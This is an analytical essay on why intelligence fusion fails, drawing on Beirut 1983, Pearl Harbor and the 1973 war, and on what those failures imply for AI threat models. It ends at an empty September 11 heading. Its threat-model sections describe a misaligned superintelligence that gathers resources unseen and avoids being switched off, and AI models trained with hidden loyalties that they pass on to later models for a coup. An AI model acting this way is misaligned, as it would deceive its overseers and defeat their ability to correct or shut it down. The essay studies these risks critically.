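# Limits of intelligence fusion and what they imply for threat models of superintelligent surveillance

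## Intelligence fusion, signal and noise

Intelligence fusion combines information from many sources and agencies into one assessment of what is happening. The sources can include intercepted calls, satellite photographs, informants, police files and newspapers, and government analysts usually do the work with the help of software. Sensor fusion is a narrower term for combining readings from several instruments, such as radar and cameras, into one estimate of what is there. Both are used in the hope that evidence too weak to show much by itself will be informative when combined.

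Surprise attacks have repeatedly succeeded against governments that already held much of the evidence they needed to expect them. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), the best-known study of such a case, describes evidence scattered among several agencies, with nobody at the centre who had put it together.

The cause of these failures matters for some AI threat models, which are accounts of how a harm could come about and what the party causing it must be able to do. In some, a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, watches a population or a rival state so well that hardly anything surprises it. A machine that reads everything would solve the problem if governments failed mainly because they had too few people to read what they had collected, but it might have been surprised too if they failed because the evidence fitted several different futures.

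### One message, from interception to decision

In intelligence work, someone collects information, someone else processes it into usable form, analysts judge what it means and warn whoever needs to know, and an official or commander decides what to do. A message from 1983 shows how much can go wrong between collection and decision.

That autumn, US Marines were stationed in Beirut as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. On or about 26 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, picked up a message from Iran's intelligence ministry to the Iranian ambassador in Damascus. *Peterson v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (Lamberth, 2003), a federal judge's opinion in a suit by survivors and victims' families, quotes from the message. The ministry directed the ambassador to contact Hussein Musawi, leader of the group Islamic Amal, and have his group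 attack the multinational force and "take a spectacular action against the United States Marines". On 23 October, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the Marines' barracks and killed 241 American servicemen. Admiral James Lyons, a deputy chief of naval operations, learned of the intercept two days later.

Iran never appeared in court, so no defence lawyer tested this testimony, although the judge held the families to a "clear and convincing" standard of proof. The Marine commander's account agrees with the testimony. *The 1983 Marine Barracks Bombing* (Phillips, 2009) quotes the commander as writing that word of the intercept was "stuck in the intelligence pipeline until days after the attack".

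Collection often fails, but it worked for this one message. It worked less well inside Lebanon. In April, a truck bomb at the US embassy had killed 17 Americans, eight of them from the CIA, and according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 080* this crippled American human intelligence (information from agents and informants) in the region. The United States could therefore intercept an order sent from Tehran to Damascus but had few people placed to find out what became of it. Lamberth could not establish that the ambassador ever contacted Musawi. A Hezbollah member testified that the ambassador went instead to the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in Lebanon, who then planned the attack with Hezbollah leaders at a meeting in Baalbek. An analyst who had read the message within the hour and set a watch on Musawi might well have been watching the wrong group, and no amount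 of computing could have recovered conversations that nobody recorded.

Processing covers the decrypting, translating and sorting that raw intercepts need before an analyst can use them. The commander's word "pipeline" does not identify which stage held up the Beirut message. A later delay occurred in translation. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic, "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow", and CBS News reported that nobody translated them until 12 September. *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002) reports that the agency had graded them "high priority" but not "top priority". Instant machine translation would have removed this two-day wait for scarce human translators, but the messages gave no time, place or target, and months afterwards the agencies were still unsure whether they referred to the attacks at all.

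At the analysis step, the Iranian message would have been one of many warnings. The Marines received more than 100 warnings of car bombs between May and 23 October 1983, and the threats they described seldom materialised. An order from a foreign ministry ought to have stood out, but neither account of the message includes a date or a method. Analysts also read new reports through premises they already hold. The introductory pages of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2022), which the CIA first published in 1999, raise the question of how often a mistaken premise came from the analysts' own model rather than from evidence, and how often analysts already had information that should have made them question it. The same pages present Heuer's research as a serious challenge to the usual remedy after a failure, which is to hire more expertise.

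An analyst who suspects an attack then has to choose between warning now and waiting for more evidence, which uses up time the defender needs. Blum and Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat this as a decision problem. The choice depends on how much each signal should change the analyst's probabilities, whether the signals are independent or correlated (two reports of one rumour are worth less than two separate reports), and how fast the crisis is moving. In a 1979 paper on secret nuclear weapons programmes (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009), Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter measure usable warning time from the moment when someone reliably tells the signal from the noise. By that measure, the four weeks between the interception and the bombing contained no usable warning time.

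Warnings also have to reach the people who can use them. After the embassy bombing, the FBI wrote a report on how the bombers had used ordinary gas bottles to multiply the blast. The report stayed within FBI, CIA and State Department channels and didn't reach the Marine commander, who had most use for it. A successful warning can also discredit whoever gave it, because the forecast looks false if the attacker sees the target on alert and calls off the plan. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, takes this paradox from the historian Avi Shlaim.

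Even if the message had reached the Marine commander on 27 September, somebody would still have had to change the posture of a force whose orders suited peacekeeping. The rules of engagement barred the men from carrying a round in the chamber unless an officer directly ordered it or they needed to use deadly force immediately in self-defence. The commander testified that the position was acceptable only because the mission was to be a visible presence. Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing* reported that a House subcommittee later blamed slack security as well as poor intelligence gathering, and accused the whole chain of command of "very serious errors in judgment".

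Betts holds that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and that their psychology explains more of the major failures than analysts' oversights do. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which counts procrastination, internal disagreement and people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion" among the sources of surprise. Military planning can build in this habit of waiting for certainty. Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) argues that sorting warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security, because they plan on receiving the unambiguous kind. A machine could speed up every step before the decision, but a threat model that also needs the machine to make the decision should state that as a separate assumption.

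### Three levels of fusion

Engineers commonly describe fusion with a model that the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence body, drew up in 1987. In the version that *Smart Technologies* summarises, level 1 refines estimates of an object's position and identity, level 2 assesses the situation and level 3 assesses the threat. Steinberg and Bowman, in *Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model*, call these entity, situation and impact assessment, and place one level below them for raw signals and one above for managing the process. The Beirut truck can illustrate the three middle levels.

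Object-level fusion combines several readings of an object into one estimate. If a camera on the airport road, a sentry and a passing patrol each report a truck, a person or a program must first decide whether the reports describe one truck or three, a problem called data association. They can then pool the reports to better estimate where the truck is and what it is. The bombers aimed their deception at this level. According to the testimony before Lamberth, they painted their truck to match the one that regularly delivered water. Even a flawless tracking system would have reported a water truck with high confidence if it relied on appearance.

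The situation level concerns relations between objects. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* gives scene understanding and force structure analysis (working out how an army's units fit together) as typical uses. On the morning of the attack, the bombers ambushed the real water truck and had an observer on a hill near the barracks. Each fact alone was unremarkable in a city at war, but if a system had combined them with a sighting of an identical truck still driving towards the airport, there would have been grounds for alarm.

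At the level of intent, the watcher infers what somebody means to do and what would follow. The driver's purpose was plain once the truck had circled the parking lot behind the barracks and sped up, but by then only seconds were left. Before that, the only evidence of it was in conversations, preparations at a warehouse and one intercepted message. Because no instrument measures intention directly, the watcher has to infer it from words and behaviour, both of which an adversary can stage. A mistake at a lower level, such as identifying a bomb as a water truck, also carries into every later judgement.

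### Signal, noise and the measures of a search

A signal is evidence that bears on an event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading material around it. Wohlstetter made these terms standard in writing on intelligence by arguing that Pearl Harbor came as a surprise because there was too much irrelevant material, not too little relevant material. Whether a report is signal or noise depends on what the reader is trying to learn. A report of snipers near Beirut airport is signal to an officer planning patrols but mostly noise to one trying to foresee a truck bomb.

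Four further terms describe how well a search performs, and a kitchen example can define them. A pitting machine has left the stone in 10 of a baker's 1,000 cherries. The baker presses each cherry and sets aside any that feels hard. Hardness from a stone is the signal, and hardness from unripe flesh is noise. The baker sets aside 9 of the 10 cherries with stones and 99 of the 990 without.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
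|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the thing sought is in the population searched | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Recall | The share of real cases that the search finds | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of innocent cases that the search wrongly flags | 99 of 990, or 10% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are real | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

Recall and the false-alarm rate describe the detector, but precision also depends on the base rate. When the target is rare, even a good detector can produce a list made up mostly of false alarms.

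A single accuracy figure hides all this. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He was right well over 90 percent of the time, but his recall was zero because he missed both wars.

The baker has two advantages over an intelligence agency. The baker can cut open a suspect cherry with almost no effort, whereas American forces in Beirut seldom had any means of following up a lead. The baker also doesn't face an adversary who is trying to hide the stones.

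### Four questions a watcher may ask

"Knowing what is going on" involves answering several kinds of question, some much harder than others. The question of who or where somebody is already has an answer, which usually leaves physical traces, so more sensors and better matching tend to help. The question of what is happening now also has an answer already, but finding it requires understanding how people and things are related, and some of those relations are secret. A person's intentions are harder still to determine, because the person may be undecided, may be bluffing or may change their mind. What will happen next may not be settled yet, because it can depend on accidents and on choices that several people have yet to make.

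The Iranian message shows the difference between the last two. On 26 September 1983 the NSA had a record of what the ministry in Tehran wanted, but Hezbollah and the Revolutionary Guard had not yet held the meeting at which they settled on simultaneous attacks on the American and French barracks. A reader of the message could have been right about the intention but could not have known the date of the attacks, because the plan was not yet that detailed.

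Evidence on one of these questions therefore transfers poorly to the others. A system that can find any named person in a city within seconds may be no better than a newspaper reader at predicting whether that person's government will go to war. The performance of sensor fusion in combat and experiments on linking records mostly test how well a system can identify or locate people. Mass surveillance systems add some evidence on how well a system can tell what is happening now. The best evidence on judging intentions comes from inquiries into surprise attacks, and the best evidence on predicting what happens next comes from forecasting tests and the mathematics of chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

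### Three meanings of "too much data"

After a surprise, officials often complain that they had too much data, which can mean that there was too much to read. Betts recalls that even during a brief, low-level job on the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. The untranslated messages of September 2001 are another example. More computing power relieves this shortage of human attention almost completely if the material is already in a form that machines can access.

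It can also mean that too much of the material misleads. The car-bomb warnings in Beirut were short enough for anyone to read, but nearly all of them pointed to attacks that never came, and factions in the country also attacked one party in the hope that it would blame and hit another. A program can check each informant's past performance, detect that five reports come from one rumour, or catch a duplicate water truck. But if a true tip and a false one look alike in every recorded respect, no calculation can tell them apart. Only new collection can, and it brings in more noise along with any signals it finds.

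The evidence may also fit too many explanations. The same troop movements can fit an exercise, a bluff or an invasion, and an analyst who has read every page and caught every lie may still be unable to rule any of them out. Betts lists ambiguous evidence among the reasons analysts can't be certain. Much of the rest of his argument that intelligence failures are inevitable concerns how human leaders think and their limited time, constraints a machine need not share, but the problem of ambiguity applies to machines too. More computing may even lengthen the list of explanations, since a tireless analyst will think of more of them.

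A machine could handle the uncertainty better. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* argues that methods which try to eliminate uncertainty can make estimates less accurate and less clear, and that analysts should assess it instead. An AI could assign a probability to each explanation and revise it with every report, without a committee's urge to settle on one explanation. Its estimate would stay uncertain until it received evidence that one explanation predicted and the others did not. An adversary who understands this will hide such evidence for as long as possible, as the bombers in Beirut did until their truck was in the parking lot.

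## What the threat models assume an AI would know

How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the watcher wants to do. A secret police force can misjudge many people and still keep a country afraid, but a general who plans to destroy another state's nuclear weapons must find every submarine. Writers on AI risk have described both kinds of watcher. Only some of these watchers need near-omniscience, meaning knowledge of almost everything relevant about a population or adversary, almost immediately and with few errors.

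### The High-tech Panopticon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The threat of prison would stop most people, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would go ahead whatever the penalty. In today's population of about 8 billion, that means more than 8,000 people.

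Deterrence doesn't work on these people, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom sketches a system for this called the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (the name is deliberately Orwellian) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads video and sound continuously, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, the objects nearby and other cues in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Most buildings and vehicles would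 have such sensors.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could watch everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world GDP, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The officers' workload depends on how often the software raises an alert. At five minutes per alert, the stations would need about 330,000 full-time officers worldwide if each wearer triggered one alert a year, and about 17 million if each triggered one a week. Bostrom also suggests a version in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each anonymised clip and the authorities see it only if at least ten vote to investigate. A more capable AI could do most of this reviewing, so a shortage of human reviewers isn't a lasting obstacle.

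The system has to recognise an attack from camera footage of the preparations. Bostrom says feasibility depends on how long the weapon takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether they differ from behaviour nobody wants to ban. In the glass-and-battery world, that difference would be hard to see, because somebody wiring a metal plate might be mending a radio. Warning time could also be very short, since in the most extreme version a person could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon.

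Bostrom is fairly relaxed about false alarms. He suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the terms of the cherry example, that is a precision of about 1%. This is still a demanding standard. If there were 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, it would allow 800,000 wrongful imprisonments, which is a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, compared with the baker's one in ten.

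How many plotters the system may miss depends on how much damage each can do. Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. If each of the 8,000 could kill a million people and police stopped 85% of them, the other 1,200 would ruin 1,200 cities and kill about 15% of the world's population, though the economy would probably have collapsed long before then. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, missing a single plotter would be enough to cause devastation, and for this case Bostrom asks every state to prevent misuse with "virtually perfect reliability".

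Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could already contain much of this range of threats. He leaves open whether any black ball exists, and he does not judge overall whether to build the system, which could also protect a despotic government from rebellion.

### A government staffed by AI

A despot could manage with much less reliable surveillance. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak counts harm to democracy among the most important risks of AI. Barak works at OpenAI and wrote in a personal capacity, soon after the company signed a contract with the US Department of War. Barak argues that authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient bureaucracies to spy on and control their citizens. In East Germany, about 1% of the population served as informers, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret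 police. People in such a bureaucracy may leak documents or refuse an illegal order, and rulers have gone to great lengths to keep them loyal. AI officials could be loyal to whoever controlled their training or their prompts.

Barak argues that none of this requires "Nobel laureate" intelligence. A government already has a monopoly on violence, so its AI doesn't have to invent a weapon or defeat an army. The work is mostly ordinary office work, such as reading files and opening cases. For example, Barak thought the models of early 2026 were arguably at or near the level needed to automate much of the work of the IRS, the US tax agency. The leaders of an automated agency could then start large-scale tax investigations of their political enemies.

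Making each AI agent well behaved might not prevent this. An agent that receives one taxpayer's file can audit it correctly and lawfully without any way of knowing that somebody chose the taxpayer for political reasons. A human auditor may work out what is going on from reading the news after work, but Barak describes a language model as existing only for the length of its task. The scheme therefore works partly because each agent is far from omniscient. Agents with long memories, or with access to the whole list of targets, might notice the pattern, and Barak expects AI to be useful for oversight as well as surveillance.

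The rulers need to know who opposes them and something they can use against each opponent. Much of that is in tax records, messages and data that governments can buy from companies. They don't need to predict what an opponent will do next year. Investigating the wrong person does them little harm and may even help them, since people who fear that anyone could be next tend to watch what they say. They can also miss some real opponents, because a protest movement that loses most of its organisers may well collapse. Barak argues similarly that safeguards against misuse don't have to be perfect to prevent *mass* surveillance.

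Some governments already use AI to make surveillance cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six deployed systems, including American licence-plate readers and a Chinese policing platform. It found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. One was that users followed the rules so loosely that human oversight meant little. The restraint that Barak fears losing may therefore be weaker than it looks, even while people still hold the jobs.

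Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines a more ambitious use of loyal AI. The report assumes systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which it describes as far beyond the AI of April 2025. A head of state might push for military robots that obey presidential orders, and an army in a hurry might accept robots trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. The head of an AI company might have its AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass the loyalty to the next, until the army bought robots that had it. Or a few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, hack the army's machines or find weak points in a constitution.

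Even so, the plotters don't need to know much about the country they mean to seize. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. The plotters would need to know which units could reach them in time and who commands those units, and a good staff officer might already know most of that. A hidden loyalty depends more on auditors failing to find it than on what the plotters know.

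Plotters who replace people with AI also need less surveillance. One officer who talks can ruin a human conspiracy, so its leaders have to watch their own followers, which they wouldn't need to do with an army of loyal machines. Forethought adds that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working once AI could do the strikers' jobs, which would give a ruler less reason to track every dissident.

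### A superintelligence with its own goals

People give the orders in all of these cases. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares instead describe a superintelligence that pursues goals its makers never intended. They expect it to kill everyone, largely as a side effect of using the Earth's matter and energy for those goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. In their book's illustrative story, many copies of an AI named Sable work together to gather resources while people don't understand what is happening. Sable has to anticipate how AI companies, governments and the public would react to each move. Its forecasts don't all have to be right, because at many points it tries several tactics and needs only one to work. Yudkowsky and Soares often assume that a promising tactic fails, to make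 the AI's task harder.

The book defines superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, at least on problems "where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". Some critics complain that the book makes its machines all-knowing, but that qualification allows for things that no mind could predict much better than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that a cycle of AIs building smarter AIs would eventually run into physical limits.

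Yudkowsky and Soares are more explicit in an online supplement to the book, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A person who plays against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. They write that this is because the stronger player knows "relatively more truths" about where the possible lines of play lead, though nobody, including Stockfish, knows all of them. Their text suggests that they assume a very large advantage, not omniscience.

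The charge probably owes something to Yudkowsky's earlier writing. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes a 2008 passage in which a superintelligence with a webcam is seriously considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The claim is extravagant, but it concerns a law of nature that holds everywhere. Three frames of an apple contain no information about the location of a particular missile. *The Problem*, another statement of the case for concern, expects strong AIs to "fall well outside the human capability range". That too describes how well an AI would reason, not what it could observe.

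This difference doesn't show up in chess, because both players can see the whole board. Stockfish is uncertain only about consequences it hasn't had time to calculate. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would also be uncertain about facts it had never observed, such as what a few officials said to each other in a room without a microphone. In poker, where players can't see each other's cards, the better player wins over an evening but loses plenty of individual hands. The better player also looks for ways of playing that don't depend much on the hidden cards. An AI could likewise look for plans that don't depend much on facts it doesn't know, and unlike a poker player, it could learn some of those facts by hacking a phone or bribing an aide.

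How far this helps the AI depends on whether its takeover is more like a series of bets or a single bet. A failed investment or a rejected bribe would do it little harm. Discovery might end the takeover if it happened while the AI still ran on computers that people could find and switch off. But people would have to act on the discovery, and American forces in Beirut changed little despite many warnings. Similarly, the book notes that leaded petrol stayed on sale for a long time despite clear signs of harm. In this threat model, humans are the ones at risk of surprise, so the weaknesses that make governments easy to surprise would help the AI.

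Arguments about the limits of prediction therefore weaken these threat models less than they may seem to. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues from chaos theory that even a superintelligence could never be very good at some tasks. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts such limits but replies that an AI could outsmart humanity anyway. Both can be right, since an AI that can't forecast the weather a month ahead may still plan better than people, who can't either. Whether that advantage would be enough is harder to say. A review on the legal affairs site Lawfare says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

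### A first strike that leaves nothing to strike back

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A counterforce attack tries to remove that ability by destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez in the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026) that a "splendid first strike" on an entire arsenal would require pinpointing every one of the rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that such a strike is nearly impossible now because no attacker knows where all the launchers and submarines are, or has missiles fast and precise enough to destroy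 the silos before the defender can launch.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in detail how a state with a lead in AI might overcome both problems by the mid-2030s. The AI in this scenario isn't necessarily superintelligent, and it contributes mainly through engineering. By automating much of the design and production work, it makes surveillance satellites, precise missiles and interceptors cheap enough to build in huge numbers. Pimpale estimates that the leading state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into a usable first strike.

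An attacker has much more to find when the defender expects an attack. In peacetime, most of a country's nuclear weapons are in places the attacker already knows: silos, ports, airfields and the garrisons where mobile launchers park. Only a handful of submarines at sea have unknown positions. Pimpale therefore considers a strike "out of the blue" the most feasible kind. Once a defender raises its alert level, launchers disperse onto roads and into shelters, and more submarines leave port. The defender can also add decoys and tunnels fairly quickly.

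The attacker's estimate of each target's position has to stay accurate only for the few minutes a missile takes to arrive. Pimpale expects missiles fired from submarines near the coast to reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the defender's leaders would need 15 or more to assess the attack and order a reply. Silos don't move, but a truck-mounted launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost 7 kilometres from its last known position when the warhead arrives.

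An attacker has very little room for error with submarines, which Lawfare describes as "small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean". If five are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others, it will find all five only 77% of the time. A Russian or Chinese missile submarine carries 12 to 16 missiles, so in nearly a quarter of cases the attacker would face retaliation from at least a dozen. The attacker also has to know that there are five. If its sensors have never detected one of the submarines, nothing in their data shows that it is missing, and the attacker could easily mistake an incomplete list for a complete one.

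Pimpale relies on missile defence to stop whatever the strike misses, and calls it the part that makes the plan viable. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, and each shot succeeded or failed independently, it could engage 11 missiles and would stop all of them about 63% of the time. Today's defences therefore couldn't reliably make up for one missed submarine. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, so that the attacker would need very good knowledge rather than perfect knowledge. A ruler willing to lose a city or two could tolerate a few more misses.

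The leading state might instead reveal what it could do and demand surrender without firing anything. For the threat to work, the other side would have to believe that none of its submarines would survive, and it would start work on countermeasures as soon as it learned of the threat. Pimpale thinks the leader could stay ahead of those countermeasures because better AI would let it adapt faster. Lalwani and Winter-Levy conclude that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

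### Tolerance for error

| Threat model | What the watcher must know | About how many | How far ahead | Errors it can tolerate | Does one miss defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon | Who has begun preparing an act of mass killing | Everyone, about 8 billion people | From the first visible step to the attack, perhaps hours | About a hundred innocent people jailed per plotter, but almost no misses | Yes, if one person can kill billions |
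| Government staffed by AI | Who opposes the rulers, and what they can use against each opponent | Up to a whole country, or a few key people for a coup | Little or not at all | Many, of both kinds | No, though exposure could stop a coup at an early stage |
| Superintelligence with its own goals | How people and institutions would respond to its moves | A few companies and governments in detail, the rest of humanity in outline | Months or years, roughly | Many failed tactics | Seldom, unless people discover it while they can still shut it down |
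| Nuclear first strike | Where every weapon is that could strike back | A few submarines in peacetime, and many more submarines and launchers on alert | Minutes | Some wasted shots at decoys, and only as many misses as missile defence can stop | Yes, unless missile defence stops what the strike missed or the attacker accepts losing cities |

The number of people or objects to track is a poor guide to difficulty. A government watching a hundred million citizens has an easier job than an attacker in peacetime who must find five submarines, because the government gains something from each opponent it identifies, while the attacker gains almost nothing from finding only four of the five.

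This also changes how much an opponent can gain by hiding. One submarine that avoids detection can preserve deterrence for a whole country, whereas a dissident who does so is safer but makes the movement's other members no harder to find. A state that fears a first strike can therefore concentrate on hiding a small part of its arsenal, while citizens who fear an AI bureaucracy would need protections that cover most of them.

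Evidence that even well-equipped watchers sometimes miss something large is a serious problem for a first strike and for the strictest form of the panopticon. It is hardly a problem for Barak's tax agency, which could lose track of a third of its targets and still ruin the rest.

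## Pearl Harbor, 1973 and September 11: what the inquiries found

Official inquiries are good sources on how well-equipped intelligence services miss something large, because investigators can compel testimony and open secret files. Much of what scholars believe about surprise attacks comes from the US Congress's investigation of Pearl Harbor, Israel's Agranat Commission on the war of October 1973, and the 9/11 Commission. In each case the government had evidence that looked obvious afterwards, but the evidence was held up at different points, so a machine that reads quickly would have helped far more in some cases than in others.

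### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic cipher, which they called PURPLE, for more than a year. According to a 1991 essay by the historian David Kahn, republished by HistoryNet, the Army and Navy solved and translated 50 to 75 messages a day, under the cover name Magic. Officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to a few top officials, then took them back and burned them.

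Most PURPLE messages took only hours to solve. Messages in consular codes took an average of a week to intercept, translate and deliver. On 15 November, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report twice a week, at irregular times, on the ships in harbour. The Navy didn't finish solving that message until 3 December. The Japanese fleet's own code was still almost unreadable.

Secrecy also kept Magic from people who needed it. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of the congressional findings, reports that the general in charge of the Army's intelligence branch never had access to it, although one of his subordinates helped deliver it. For more than six months, two senior admirals in Washington thought, without checking, that Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander in Hawaii, was receiving Magic, when he was getting only occasional paraphrases.

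In the first days of December, Kimmel learned that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. Nearly every expert witness took this as a sign of war. Kimmel didn't think it vital and didn't pass it on to General Walter Short, the Army commander whose main job was to protect the fleet. Short testified that the news would have affected him more than anything else.

The committee doubted that more information would have made much difference, because the two commanders had already explained away much of what they had. On the evening of 6 December, an officer showed Short the transcript of a tapped telephone call in which somebody in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about flights, searchlights and ships. Short and his intelligence chief replied that the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the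 Army had its radar, guns and fighters on alert. The next morning, Army radar detected the raid more than 130 miles out, but nobody acted on it. The Army then tracked the aircraft flying back north towards their carriers, but Kimmel said that this information took two days to reach him.

Congress put the main blame on the two commanders. Wohlstetter argued instead that the danger looks clear only in hindsight. The columnist Richard Bernstein, writing about a later plot in *Intelligence Has Its Limitations*, counts 15 signals of the attack in Wohlstetter's book, but there was also evidence that pointed elsewhere in every case. Japan was preparing to advance south, and an attack on Siberia also looked possible. Japanese consulates were spying on many ports. Kahn reports that between August and early December, 59 intercepts about ship movements concerned the Philippines and only 20 concerned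 Hawaii.

Earlier false alarms made the evidence harder to believe. The Hawaiian garrison had gone on full alert in June 1940 for an attack that never came. Kimmel had received so many mistaken reports of submarines that he waited for confirmation when a destroyer attacked a real one outside the harbour, about an hour before the air raid. Earlier correct guesses also misled the fleet's radio analysts. When Japan's carriers disappeared from radio traffic in February and July 1941, the analysts correctly guessed that they were in home waters. Because they had been right before, they wrongly made the same guess when the carriers disappeared again in November.

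Japan encouraged the belief that its carriers were still training at home by sending fake radio traffic and giving crowds of sailors leave in Tokyo. Even so, Blum and Paté-Cornell's model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the carriers' silence as informative in itself. They also note that an improbable attack can still deserve a warning if its consequences would be bad enough. A machine might well have weighed probability against consequences better than Kimmel's staff did, but it would have had the same two reassuring precedents to learn from.

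### October 1973

Israel's analysts had read nearly all the important intelligence before Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had watched both armies mass for more than a week. On 4 October, a reconnaissance flight photographed the largest Egyptian build-up yet along the Suez Canal, and that night the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.

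Aman interpreted all this through what Israelis came to call the conception, a settled assumption about an adversary that shapes how new evidence is read. Aman assumed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and that Syria wouldn't go to war without Egypt. Egypt didn't have the aircraft, so Aman concluded that the troops at the canal were probably on exercise. Egypt had held many exercises there.

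The conception rested on excellent sources, including documents from inside the Egyptian leadership, and it described Egyptian policy accurately until October 1972, when President Anwar Sadat told his generals that they would fight with the weapons they had. They planned to cross the canal and stop within the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles. They therefore no longer needed to destroy Israel's air force first, but Aman was still relying on the conception a year later.

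On 5 October, Aman distributed an assessment that listed signs of an Egyptian offensive but put the probability of war at "low". Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command, had written twice that week that the exercise might be cover for a real crossing, but his superior did not send the reports up. An earlier false alarm contributed here too. Israel had partly mobilised in the spring of 1973, at considerable expense, and no attack had come. Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, had called war unlikely at the time and gained authority from the episode.

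Before dawn on 6 October, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, passed on a warning from its best Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, that war would begin at around sunset that day. Israel started calling up its reserves that morning, but the attack came within a few hours, well before sunset.

The Agranat Commission's interim report of April 1974 found that Aman had received plenty of warning material but misjudged it because it clung to the conception. The commission also criticised Zeira for promising the army enough notice to mobilise when Aman had no good grounds for that promise. It recommended removing Zeira and the chief of staff, David Elazar, and having other bodies produce rival assessments. Aman later set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view, but Israel was surprised again in October 2023.

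An AI with access to Aman's files would have had good reason to adopt the conception too. With better judgement, rather than faster reading, it might have kept asking what Egypt could attempt without the aircraft, and noticed that the evacuation of Soviet families was much harder to explain if Egypt was only holding an exercise than if it was preparing to attack.

### September 11

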